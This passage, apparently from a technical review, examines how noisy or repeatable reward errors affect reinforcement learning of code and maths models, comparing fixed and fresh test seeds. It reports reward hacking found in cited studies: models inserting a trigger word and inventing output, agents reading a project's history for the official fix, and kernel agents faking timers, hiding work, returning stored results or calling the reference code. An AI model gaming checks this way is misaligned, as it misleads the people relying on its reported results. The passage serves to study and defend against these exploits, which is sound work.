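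These losses are larger than those Plesner and colleagues found when they reversed the rewards of whole groups at a 20% rate. The tasks and models differ, but so does the structure of the errors, which are independent here. Independent errors also did more damage than whole-group errors in the code experiments.

The corrections may work for a different reason than their formulas suggest. By default, the backward correction subtracts the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group. This cancels a, and 1 − a − b then affects only the size of the step. The result is close to ordinary GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues saw a benefit from removing that division when a learned reward model supplied noisy scores, so the same change may explain much of the gain here. The correction also did worse when the experimenters set its error rates above the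 true values, as one would expect if its main effect were to lengthen the steps.

For a property-based test with a sound property, b is zero. The forward weights become −1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, so the model learns only from failures. These weights are the plain reward minus 1, so the expected gradient is unchanged. The forward correction also can't distinguish faulty programs that pass from correct ones. The backward correction would need a single value of a, but faulty programs pass with different probabilities, so no single value fits them all.

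The forward correction could still be useful when correct code sometimes fails by chance. In experiments with a real rule-based checker, a small language model rechecked a random 10% of rejected answers. The method multiplies the number of overturned rejections by ten to estimate how many correct answers the checker rejected, then uses that estimate to calculate b. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, combining these rechecks with the forward correction raised the average score from 31.6 to 33.7. For a property-based test, replaying the failing input is a simpler way to recheck a failure.

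### Letting a hash decide the errors

The same paper includes a test in which errors are repeatable in principle. The test applied a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed but random-looking number, to the problem's source, the reference answer and the model's full solution. That number determined whether the verdict was reversed, so an identical solution to the same problem always received the same verdict. The false-positive rate was 20%. The false-negative rate was 5% for answers in standard formats and 45% for those in riskier formats, such as decimals.

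Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 on the six benchmarks before training. Training without a correction lowered this average to 17.6, while training with a correction raised it to 31.2 (backward correction) and 31.9 (forward correction).

The test cannot show whether repeatable errors do more harm than resampled ones, even though performance fell below that of the untrained model, because it also raised the error rates and made them depend on the format. Exact repeats must also have been rare, since the standard set-up made one pass through the training problems, with eight solutions to each, and two long solutions hardly ever match word for word. The hash therefore probably behaved much like a new random draw for every solution.

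The result is still surprising, because the verdicts favoured correct answers. Even in the riskier formats, a correct answer passed 55% of the time and a wrong one 20%. *Rate or Fate?* predicts that such noise should slow learning without reversing it. The two corrected runs learned well from verdicts with the same error rates, so the verdicts contained enough information. The uncorrected run probably failed because of how GRPO turned the verdicts into updates. Training can therefore fail to improve a model even when the reward favours correct answers on average.

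### The dispute over how much noise training tolerates

Two papers on mathematics problems reach opposite conclusions about reward errors. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, report that capable models are highly robust to them. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of the group's mean. For a random share of questions, they reversed the rewards of all four sampled answers. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, the model's score rose from 5% to a peak of 75.9% with accurate rewards and 72.0% with 40% of questions reversed. Training collapsed when 50% were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B, which gained less from training even with accurate rewards, tolerated errors poorly.

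Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, put the errors in the reference answers instead. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn almost as well from entirely wrong reference answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset with GPT-5 Pro and by hand and removed 16.4% of it, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were right. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9% lower than with correct ones, and no better than when the model was rewarded only for putting its final answer in the required format. The loss grew from 1.5% with 10% of the reference answers wrong to 9.8% with all of them wrong.

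In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model went through the problems three times, and each wrong reference answer stayed the same on every pass. Lv and colleagues chose the reversed questions at random, but their experiment can't show whether redrawing that choice each time a question repeats would matter. Their 150 training steps covered 19,200 questions from a set of 57,000, so few questions can have come up twice, and any averaging took place across different questions.

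Zhu and Kang object that random reversals are a poor model of the usual checkers, which always give the same verdict on the same answer. This criticism is fair if the aim is to predict the effect of a bad answer key, but it applies less to fresh seeds, where the verdict on a faulty program does vary.

The measured losses are closer than the titles suggest. Lv and colleagues lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 when the reward was reversed on 40% of questions. Zhu and Kang lost a little over 3% on the same benchmark with half of the reference answers wrong. Part of the disagreement is about what to compare these losses with. The 3.8-point drop is small compared with the full rise in accuracy from 5% to 76%, but most of that rise did not depend on checking answers. When Lv and colleagues rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "First I need to", accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, although it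 later declined as the answers became too long. Accurate checking added 5.6 points to that peak, and 40% noise removed about two thirds of that gain.

Wrong reference answers and reversed rewards also mislead a model in different ways. Reversing a question rewards every wrong answer to it. A wrong reference answer rewards only one, and if the model never gives that answer, all the rewards are zero and the question has no effect. In Zhu and Kang's data the model gave it often, because the wrong answers came from the same model before training. Its average reward was 149% higher than on correct data, since matching its own favourite mistakes was easier than solving the problems. (Random whole numbers as reference answers did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7–27.8% less accurate than before training.)

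Ordinary human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples that ask a model to turn a question into a database query, and found errors in 62% of them. Five larger models were 5.7–12.1% more accurate when trained on the corrected examples than on the originals. Each run went through the examples ten times, so training on the originals repeated every mistake.

Zhu and Kang also tested the forward correction, using the true error rates, and four other variants of GRPO. With half of the reference answers wrong, all five stayed 3.1–7.3% below training on correct answers, and none consistently beat plain GRPO. The forward correction had worked much better on random errors. This makes sense because under random errors, a correct answer to any question still passes most of the time. When a question's reference answer is wrong, a correct answer fails every time, and a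 weight based on the average error rate cannot change that.

Two papers also disagree about the effect of independent errors. Lv and colleagues expected separate errors for each answer to slow training without much effect on the final result, so they reversed the rewards for whole questions instead. Plesner and colleagues found that separate errors did more harm than errors shared across a question when training with GRPO. The difference in algorithms may explain this, since Lv and colleagues used PPO, which does not compare each answer's reward with the others in its group or divide by the group's standard deviation.

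### Reversed verdicts and missed faults

One way to predict the effect of fresh seeds from these results is to compare the average difference in reward between correct and faulty programs. With 100 lists per run, correct programs earn 0.63 more on average than programs with the 1% fault. Reversing 20% of verdicts leaves almost the same difference, 0.60, so by this measure the small loss at 20% noise is encouraging for fresh seeds.

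But random reversals affect badly wrong programs as often as nearly correct ones, whereas errors from random inputs mostly consist of passing nearly correct ones. Random inputs should therefore interfere with training less than reversals do while the model is learning to write roughly correct code, and more when only rare faults remain.

The code experiments would not reveal the second problem. Plesner and colleagues evaluated their models on three fixed unit tests per problem, and a program that fails on 1% of inputs would usually pass all three. Two models could get the same validation score even if one wrote correct programs and the other's had rare faults. Detecting the difference would require many more validation inputs.

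One of their smaller experiments is closer to what happens when tests miss faults. For each group, they randomly decided whether to raise all failing programs to full marks and, separately, whether to lower all passing programs to zero. If they made only one of these changes, every program had the same reward and the model learned nothing about correctness from that group. If they made both, the rewards were reversed. Making only the first change has the same effect as using a shared seed whose lists happen to miss the only fault in a group.

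With a 50% chance of full marks and a 5% chance of zeros, about half of the groups contributed nothing and 2.5% were reversed. The best validation score was still 0.878, compared with an average of 0.900 for accurate rewards. Swapping the two probabilities gave 0.896. The two settings produce practically the same distribution of advantages, so the gap between their scores is probably luck. One run per setting is too few to measure a loss of a point or two, but the results do suggest that a model can learn well when many groups are uninformative, provided that few are misleading.

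These experiments do not show that noise makes a model generalise better. Some noisy runs, such as GLM4 9B with 10% noise, scored higher than the matching runs with accurate rewards. But Plesner and colleagues had few runs and no untouched test set, and they state that their results do not establish that noise prevents overfitting. Reversing verdicts at random with probability p lowers the expected reward to 1 − p both for a general solution and for a program that merely stores the answers to the three tests. Unlike new inputs, reversals therefore do not favour the general solution, which is a reason not to expect them to improve generalisation.

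Errors that depend on the program can have a different effect. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted the results. It ran at temperature zero, where a model picks its most likely output, so the same program should almost always have received the same prediction. With the small Qwen3 4B as judge, the trained model's validation score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the validation score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. The judges differed in both how often they were wrong and which programs they misjudged, and each was used in only one run. Even so, Qwen3 8B showed no comparable decline when up to 30% of groups had their results reversed at random.

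## Training experiments with repeatable reward errors

If a fixed seed misses the sorting function's 1% fault, the function can earn a reward all 20 times the task comes up. With fresh seeds, the chance of 20 passes in a row is about 2 in a billion. Any other program with the same fault on the same lists also passes with the fixed seed, so rewards for many differently written programs can reinforce one mistake.

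The experiments with reversed test results provide little evidence about repeatable errors. Plesner and colleagues redrew the reversals each time a problem came up, and in the experiment that used a hash to determine the errors, the model hardly ever wrote the same solution twice. Other researchers have trained models on errors that do recur.

### Errors that a model can exploit

Gupta and Joshi take their distinction between random and systematic errors from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026). A systematic error, unlike a random one, depends on some property of the answer, such as a keyword, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the model can produce the triggering property often enough for training to reinforce it.

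*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes such false positives in checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls. Realistic bugs made the checkers accept whole families of wrong answers, and optimisation against these checkers produced high rewards but low correctness.

By these definitions, a fixed seed that misses a fault creates a systematic false positive, which is exploitable if the model sometimes writes programs with that fault. With fresh seeds, the test accepts such programs only some of the time.

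### A checker that accepts wrong sums

Egashira and colleagues trained language models to add and subtract long decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and built specific errors into an otherwise perfect checker. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, each with 64 questions and four model answers per question. No question came up twice, so a model gained nothing by remembering one, but the checker could accept the same kind of wrong answer repeatedly.

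Afterwards they tested each model on 500 new questions with the perfect checker. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Error in the checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
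| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused a delay, meaning the model learned more slowly but ended near the error-free result. That label fits OLMo less well, since it lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Even a checker that rejected everything in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese. For property-based tests, this suggests that a tolerance that always fails one style of correct program mostly just slows learning, provided that another correct style passes.

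The rule that accepted answers within 10% led to a plateau. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. Almost all the rewards in a group were then equal, so the model had little to learn from. A fixed batch of lists has the same effect once every program the model writes for a task passes, even if some are wrong.

"Certainly" also led to a plateau, since a model can put the word in front of a correct solution. But "python" led to a collapse, because the model began writing Python code to get the word into its answers, and made up the output. For the sum above, which comes to 79.637, one such answer was −33.054.

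To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues measured what they call conditional advantage. They scored the original model's answers with the perfect checker, computed each answer's advantage, and averaged the advantages of the answers containing a given phrase. They then trained a separate OLMo model for each of about 60 phrases, with that phrase as the trigger. Common phrases from worse-than-average answers led to collapse, and phrases from better-than-average answers led to a plateau. Rarer phrases from worse-than-average answers tended to disappear. For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the original answers. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat the prompt, and the model's true reward ended at 0.02. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of the original answers. The model trained with that trigger learned to solve the sums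 without the phrase, and its true reward ended at 0.89.

The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the final model's quality. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it produced worse models. So even if few of a model's incorrect programs pass a fixed test at the start, the gaps in that test may still do harm.

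### The same trigger at 100%, 80% and 50%

In an appendix, Egashira and colleagues repeat the false-positive experiments, changing only the checker, which now accepts a wrong answer with the trigger only some of the time. This experiment is the closest one here to redrawing test inputs, because the same mistake sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

Training collapsed when the checker accepted every answer with the trigger "python". When it accepted 80% of them, learning was much slower but didn't fully collapse. The Qwen model was heading for collapse at first, but it began to recover after about step 100 and finished below the error-free run. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the word, and training was close to ideal, with a slight delay. The triggers that had caused plateaus also did less harm as the acceptance rate fell.

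Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that was too low. That can't be the reason, since conditional advantage depends only on true rewards and is the same at 50% as at 100%. Average rewards explain the result better. A model that puts "python" in every answer and gets every sum wrong has an average reward equal to the acceptance rate. Qwen's average reward for solving the sums without the word is about 0.2 before training and 0.86 after error-free training. At 100%, the trigger gives a higher average reward than either. At 80%, it gives more than the untrained model gets by solving sums but less than the trained one, which fits the early decline and later recovery. At 50%, it gives more only until the model gets half the sums right. Qwen was close to that point before training, as it already got 53.3% right when it sampled its answers less randomly.

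Partial acceptance also means the model can still return to correct answers after learning to use the trigger. If the checker accepts every answer with the trigger, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward once they all contain it. If it accepts only 80% of wrong answers with the trigger, correct answers still earn 0.2 more on average.

A program that passes a test of 100 lists 80% of the time fails on 0.22% of lists, and one that passes 50% of the time fails on 0.69%. A fixed seed that misses either fault is like the 100% condition, and fresh seeds are like the 80% and 50% conditions. The comparison suggests that fresh seeds protect against a fault when its pass probability is well below the reward the model could earn with correct programs. Testing on 500 lists adds to this protection by lowering the two pass probabilities to 33% and 3%. A program that fails on one list in 10,000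 passes 99% of tests of 100 lists, so fresh seeds would be almost as bad as a fixed seed that misses the fault.

The analogy is loose, though, because a fixed seed doesn't always miss the fault. Suppose a model tends to mishandle repeated values in many tasks, which causes a 1% fault in each, and each task has its own fixed seed. The model is then rewarded despite the fault on about 37% of the tasks, so its average reward across tasks is the same as with fresh seeds. The 100% condition is a better match for a single seed that is used for every task and happens to miss the fault.

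Egashira and colleagues' checker was also equally likely to accept any wrong answer with the trigger, no matter how wrong. Fresh lists nearly always catch a program that fails on 10% of inputs, so the mistakes they miss are small. Inputs redrawn from a reasonable generator should therefore be less dangerous than the 80% condition, in which the checker accepted complete nonsense. There is also less evidence for partial acceptance than for the main results. Egashira and colleagues repeated the main runs with three random seeds, and again with a 32-billion-parameter model, and saw the same pattern of outcomes, but they describe no such repeats for partial acceptance.

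### Adding occasional perfect checks

Egashira and colleagues also tried switching between the faulty checker and the perfect one. Where the faulty checker alone caused a plateau, using the perfect one every tenth step mostly turned the plateau into a delay. With "python", training still collapsed at that rate, only a little more slowly, and preventing the collapse required the perfect checker every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so the useful signal came from the steps with the perfect one.

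This suggests that when inputs are slow to prepare, a trainer could keep a fixed set and still get much of the benefit of fresh inputs by adding a long run on new ones every few steps.

New test inputs provide information that more verdicts on the old inputs cannot. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a fixed checker that never rejects correct answers. A test can give identical verdicts in two cases, one where every passing program is correct and one where some have faults that the test misses. The model then receives the same rewards and learns the same things in both cases, so the training records are identical and a monitor that uses only those records cannot tell the cases apart.

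They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right in those two places and wrong before them. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers in full and used the errors they found to adjust the updates, 95.2% were correct. For a property-based test with fixed inputs, a long run on fresh inputs could serve as the full check, though it would miss faults outside the generator's range.

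### Three tests against a hundred

The errors in these experiments were artificial, whereas Zhang measured the effect of errors that occur naturally in MBPP, the collection of short Python problems. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the tasks, rewarding programs for passing the original tests in one arm and the extra tests in the other. Both arms used the same tasks, settings and five training seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps.

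On 292 other tasks, scored with extra tests, the model trained on the extra tests did better by only 0.20 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74), well within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

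Some of those programs were correct. Zhang audited all 2,821 of them and classed 47.57% as wrong, with a confidence interval of 36.4–60.5%. The others failed because the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task didn't allow, expected a different convention or ran out of time. An early version of the audit put the share of wrong programs at 68.84%, and the figure fell as Zhang found more defects in the extra tests. For two other small models, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%.

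The gap of 0.20 points is only partly reassuring, because with either set of tests the model improved by only 2.3–2.9 points on the MBPP tasks kept for evaluation and 1.6–1.7 points on the rest. The data barely rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the total gain.

The experiment also doesn't compare fixed inputs with fresh ones. Both sets of tests stayed the same throughout, and the extra tests, about a hundred per task, are much like a property-based test with a fixed seed. The result is therefore evidence about how thorough a fixed test needs to be, but it can't show whether redrawing the inputs would have helped.

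### Selection and learned exploitation

Zhang distinguishes two ways a model might earn rewards for wrong programs. In selection, the test accepts mistakes the model already makes. In learned exploitation, the model learns during training to pass the test without solving the task, and the share of rewarded programs that are wrong grows.

Zhang's evidence favours selection. The share was near its long-run level from the first steps. On 9 of the 11 tasks with the most persistent false positives, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among untrained models' accepted programs as among trained models'. On the task with the most such errors, the audit found 55 wrong programs, all different, so no single program was taking over. Zhang also trained the two other models for 800 steps, and the share of rewards going to wrong programs did not rise significantly in any of the 12 runs.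 The evidence is weak for one of these models, because the analysis had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points.

If the mistakes exist before training, a trainer can look for them in advance. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model, took those that passed the original tests, and calculated the share that failed the extra ones. This share predicted where false positives would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The same check would work for a fixed seed, with a long run on new inputs replacing the extra tests.

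However, selection can be harmful. In evolution, it can make a rare trait universal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows this idea from population genetics and finds that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward together help to predict how common it becomes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds that a trait linked to reward cannot spread if none of the sampled answers has it. The collapse with "python" fits this account. Training spread a habit that the two main models already had, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word during training and learned as well as it did with an accurate checker.

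We therefore still need to explain why wrong answers spread in the arithmetic experiments but not in Zhang's.

One reason is the amount of training. Each arithmetic run used 128,000 answers, whereas Zhang's counts of rewarded programs imply about 16 programs per step, or 6,400 in a 400-step run. At two groups per step, each of the 250 tasks came up about three times, and about six times in the longer runs. If a task appears only three times, training has few chances to reinforce a wrong program, even one that passes every time.

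The mistakes also differed in how widely they applied. One word worked on every arithmetic question, so every group could reinforce it. In MBPP, each gap in the tests belonged to one task. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe another shortcut that worked on almost every task. They were training a model to repair real software projects, and each project's version history contained the official fix. The share of attempts that looked beyond the current version rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. This is another reason to give each task its own seed if the seeds are fixed, since a shared seed could let the same mistake pass on every task.

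The starting share of wrong answers may matter too. Moya and colleagues derive a condition for when it grows. Let h be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and let s_C, s_W and s_R be the directions in weight space that make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers more likely as groups. Then h increases exactly when

(s_W − s_C)·(s_C − s_R) + h‖s_W − s_C‖² > 0

The second term is never negative and grows with h, because wrong answers then contribute more to the update. The first term depends on whether learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also pushes the model towards the wrongly accepted ones. If it pushes the model away from them, the first term is negative and can outweigh the second. In a simple simulation, accuracy fell throughout when h started at 50%, rose and then fell at 30%, and rose at 10%. The digit task, which ended in near-total failure, started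 with about as many wrongly accepted answers as correct ones. In Zhang's training, about 15% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and only about half of those were actually wrong. The simulation's thresholds needn't apply elsewhere, but these two cases fit its pattern of worse results when h starts higher.

### Stronger tests for a larger model

Weak tests did more visible harm in another experiment by Liu and colleagues. They began with 17,861 repair tasks and found that on 5,351 of them, a plausible but wrong fix received full marks. One task asked for a function that inverts black-and-white images, but its test called the function without checking the result, so a fix that returned the image unchanged passed.

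A language model wrote stronger tests for most of these tasks. Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the same 4,889 tasks twice, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. The model started at about 47% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. It reached 59.1% at step 200 with the stronger tests, but never got above 55.5% in 350 steps with the original ones. That difference is a sizeable part of the improvement.

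Weak tests may have done some of this harm by ending practice too early. Training dropped a task once all eight attempts in a group had passed, and by step 250 it had dropped 40.9% of tasks under the original tests and 29.0% under the stronger ones. The model probably couldn't really solve some of the extra tasks dropped under the original tests. Most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single training run, and Liu and colleagues don't identify which shortcuts the model learned.

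The tasks were also a worst case, because each had a test known to accept a wrong fix. A property-based test with 100 fixed lists is much stricter than a test that ignores the result. The 100 lists have less than a 1% chance of missing a program that fails on 5% of lists, unless the model has adapted to them. The measured losses from weak tests therefore probably overstate the harm from an unlucky seed.

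### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares fixed and fresh test inputs on the same model and tasks, but two others come closer. In an experiment by Helff and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether an answer gave the right labels for those examples. The trained models often listed the labels one by one, in effect writing a lookup table, instead of finding the rule. One model did this up to 74% of the time on hard tasks. A checker that required answers to work on logically equivalent versions of the task kept the reward close to true performance. However, these models could see the examples in the prompt, unlike a model that receives only verdicts.

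*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) trained an agent to attack simulated computer networks, using the same algorithm with either four reused networks or newly generated ones. With reused networks, learning levelled off after 250,000 of a million steps, and the agent could memorise which action followed which observation. With new networks, it needed the full million steps but scored equally well on training and test networks. One would expect this pattern from fixed and fresh seeds, but here the seeds changed the task itself, whereas in a property-based test they change only the check.

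A direct test would use a few hundred programming tasks, each with a sound property and a generator. One set of runs would give each task its own fixed seed, and the others would use shared or fresh seeds. All runs would use the same model, training steps and number of lists per program. Each task should come up at least 20 times, because persistent errors only have an effect when they are repeated. Afterwards, the experimenters would sample programs from each model and run them on perhaps 10,000 new inputs, which would almost certainly expose a fault that affects one input in 1,000.

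The runs with fixed seeds would also allow a comparison between tasks. Before training, the experimenters could sample programs to find out which common faults each task's list of test inputs misses. If a fault then became more common only on the tasks whose lists miss it, persistent reward errors would be the likely cause. If it became less common on every task, the model would be applying what it learned on some tasks to others, and fixed seeds would be safer than the worst-case bounds suggest. Repeating the experiment with a coding agent that can read the test output would also be useful, because seeing the failing inputs would make a lookup table much easier to write.

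## What current training pipelines and benchmarks do with random inputs

Teams that train models to write code have had to choose a seed policy without such an experiment. Two pipelines for programming problems, both published in 2026, generate test inputs before training and reuse them throughout. Projects on kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs), more often draw random inputs when they check a program.

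### Stored inputs for programming problems

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained models to write programs that are fast as well as correct. They started from competitive-programming problems whose original tests were small and let many wrong programs pass. To add tests, they gave each problem and one correct human solution to CWM 32B, a language model from Meta, and asked it to write code that generates test inputs. The model wrote ten generators per problem, and each produced 15 inputs, a mix of edge cases, small cases and typical ones. In a second round, they asked for large inputs to separate fast programs from slow ones.

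The expected outputs came from trusted human solutions, not from the model. The pipeline ran up to ten of these solutions on each batch of 15 inputs and kept the batch only if at least two of them agreed on every output. This produced about 110 new correctness tests per problem, stored as input-output pairs.

With the new tests, the average share of known wrong solutions that passed every test fell from 8.3% to 2.1% in a sample of 257 problems. On one problem it fell from 53% to 5%, and the new tests rejected no correct solutions. Chambon and colleagues then dropped problems on which more than 5% of the wrong solutions still passed. The tests for the remaining problems can still have gaps, and training took 10,000 steps on about 1,000 problems, so persistent errors had many chances to affect training.

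Stored inputs have a practical advantage when the reward depends on speed. The pipeline ranks a program's running time against stored times for about 135 human solutions per problem, measured on the same inputs. All of those solutions would have to be run again on each new input. Checking correctness takes less computation, since a couple of trusted solutions can supply the expected output. A trainer could therefore keep fixed inputs for measuring speed and draw fresh ones for testing correctness.

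*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* also stores its inputs, but has no trusted solutions. The model writes ten inputs per problem, one at a time, and is told to make each one structurally different from the earlier ones. A program's score is the share of inputs on which its output matches the most common output among the 16 programs in its group. Programs in the same group must run on the same inputs, as they would with a shared seed, but the inputs could change between groups. Having the model write new inputs for every group would take extra compute.

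Ten fixed inputs can fail to expose a wrong program. One task asks for the sum 1 + N + N² + … + N^M, or "inf" if the sum exceeds a billion. All 16 programs agreed on all ten inputs, but two gave the wrong answer for N = 2 and M = 29, where the sum is 1,073,741,823. The stored inputs included M = 20 and M = 30 for the same N but missed the narrow range where the two programs go wrong. New inputs would catch them only if the generator often produced sums just over the limit.

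Redrawing also can't help when most of a group makes the same mistake, because the most common output is then wrong. Of the Qwen3-4B programs with a perfect score, 44% failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Low scores were more informative, since 92% of the programs scoring 0.5 or less were wrong. Training directly on the score raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 26.0% to 27.8%, but lowered the share solved within 16 attempts from 34.4% to 30.9%. The two figures rose to 36.7% and 46.3% with a method that ignored the better half of each group, penalised low scores in the rest and limited how random the model's answers could become.

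### Tests that a model writes as code

A test can also contain the generator itself, which makes it easy to draw new inputs. In *HarnessLLM*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained models to write such tests. Their example is a sorting test much like the one described earlier.

In this setup, the model that writes the test receives the reward. Each training task includes a correct program and a buggy one. The test earns 1 if the correct program passes and the buggy one fails, 0.1 if its inputs make the two programs behave differently but its check gives the wrong result, and 0 otherwise.

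This reward can also be noisy. If a bug affects 1% of a generator's inputs and the test draws 20 of them, the maximum Liu and colleagues allowed, the test finds the bug only 18% of the time. A well-designed generator would therefore often get no reward unless its code fixes a seed that happens to trigger the bug.

After training, Qwen3-4B's tests correctly exposed 69.9% of the buggy programs from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive-programming problems. When trained instead to write pairs of inputs and expected outputs, the same model exposed 65.1%. But 9.5% of its property tests on LiveCodeBench, and 19.1% on problems from the competition site Codeforces, failed when run on the correct program. If a trainer used these tests as rewards, new seeds would not fix a wrong property. It would be safer to run each test on trusted solutions first, as Chambon and colleagues did with their generated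 inputs.

### Random tensors for GPU kernels

A kernel typically performs one operation on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. A slow but reliable reference program usually exists for the same operation, so the standard check is to run both on the same random inputs and compare their outputs, allowing for small rounding differences.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to speed up kernels for NVIDIA GPUs. They counted a kernel as correct only if it matched the reference on 1,000 random inputs, because they had found the five used in earlier work insufficient. A kernel that fails on 1% of inputs passes five random tests about 95% of the time, but passes 1,000 only about once in 23,000 attempts. One that fails on 0.1% still passes all 1,000 about 37% of the time.

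A single tensor may contain millions of random numbers, so it can reveal faults that depend on rare values. For example, if one number in a million triggers an error, a tensor of three million numbers has a 95% chance of containing at least one. But if every test uses the same tensor shape, random values will not expose a kernel that works only for that shape, however many there are.

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, point out this weakness in part of an earlier benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors. Their own Ascend benchmark covers 53 operations and varies the shapes, number formats and ranges of values. Some cases contain infinities or values at the limits of a format, and others contain only zeros. At least half of an operation's public cases have dimensions that don't line up with the blocks in which the hardware moves data most efficiently.

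Each operation has 20 public cases and 80 hidden ones. Gao and colleagues list memorising the public cases among the ways to cheat, and keep the hidden ones on the leaderboard's server to prevent it. The hidden cases are fixed, though, so repeated submissions could gradually reveal information about them, as in the leaderboard attacks described earlier. The evaluator can also run a second trial on newly drawn values and require the kernel to pass both, whereas the usual rerun rule accepts a pass on any run. This option is off in the default leaderboard set-up.

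*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, contains 235 kernel problems taken from current AI models, most with about 16 combinations of tensor sizes. The evaluator first calculates the reference outputs, then compares the submitted kernel's outputs with them over several trials with seeded random inputs.

### Which exploits new inputs stop

These repeated trials are partly a response to cheating by AI systems. When Lin and colleagues had AI agents write fast kernels for their benchmark, the benchmark's checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for exploiting the evaluation. New inputs would expose only some of these exploits.

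| What the submission did | Rejected submissions | Would new inputs expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated in lower precision than required | 259 | Only if the values drawn produce large enough rounding errors |
| Replaced functions that measure time | 134 | No |
| Hid work from the timer | 100 | No |
| Returned a stored result | 67 | Usually, if the evaluator checks the output for the new input |
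| Other exploits | About 29 | Only those that stop calculating after passing a check |

New inputs are most useful against kernels that compute an answer once and then reuse it. To catch them, the inputs only need to change between the trials of a single evaluation. A fixed seed that generates several different tensors would do that, even if the next submission received the same tensors. The success of this defence is therefore not evidence that a trainer should change the seed between evaluations. Doing so protects against a different problem, in which a model adapts to the inputs over many training steps.

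A kernel can also compute the result during the correctness check but return a stored answer during the timed run. New inputs in the correctness check don't reveal this. Lin and colleagues' evaluator therefore copies the inputs to a different memory address before each timed run, so that a kernel can't identify them by address. A language model also inspects the code.

A check on new inputs can still miss stored results. Li and colleagues found that their model had learned to reuse earlier results, and that a few of these were close enough to the right answer to pass. Stored results are most likely to pass when the output hardly depends on which random inputs are drawn. Suppose a kernel is supposed to average a million random numbers between 0 and 1. Their average is almost always within 0.001 of 0.5, so with that tolerance a kernel that always returns 0.5 passes more than 99.9% of single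 draws. It has about a 59% chance of passing 1,000 draws in a row. Changing the range of the numbers would make it fail immediately.

Timing exploits can do far more damage than the occasional stale result. In Li and colleagues' first training runs, 82 of 250 kernels moved work to where the timer didn't measure it, and the reported overall speedup rose to 18 times. The 1,000 correctness inputs couldn't detect this because the outputs were right. The fix was to stop the timer only after all the work had finished.

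New inputs also fail to catch a kernel that simply calls the reference implementation. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, when they trained GPT-5 to write kernels. Other submissions added a custom kernel that did nothing useful, or defined one but never ran it. Such code gives correct outputs on every input but doesn't do the task. To catch it, Tehrani and colleagues analysed whether the program could reach a custom kernel, and then had a second copy of GPT-5 look for known tricks.

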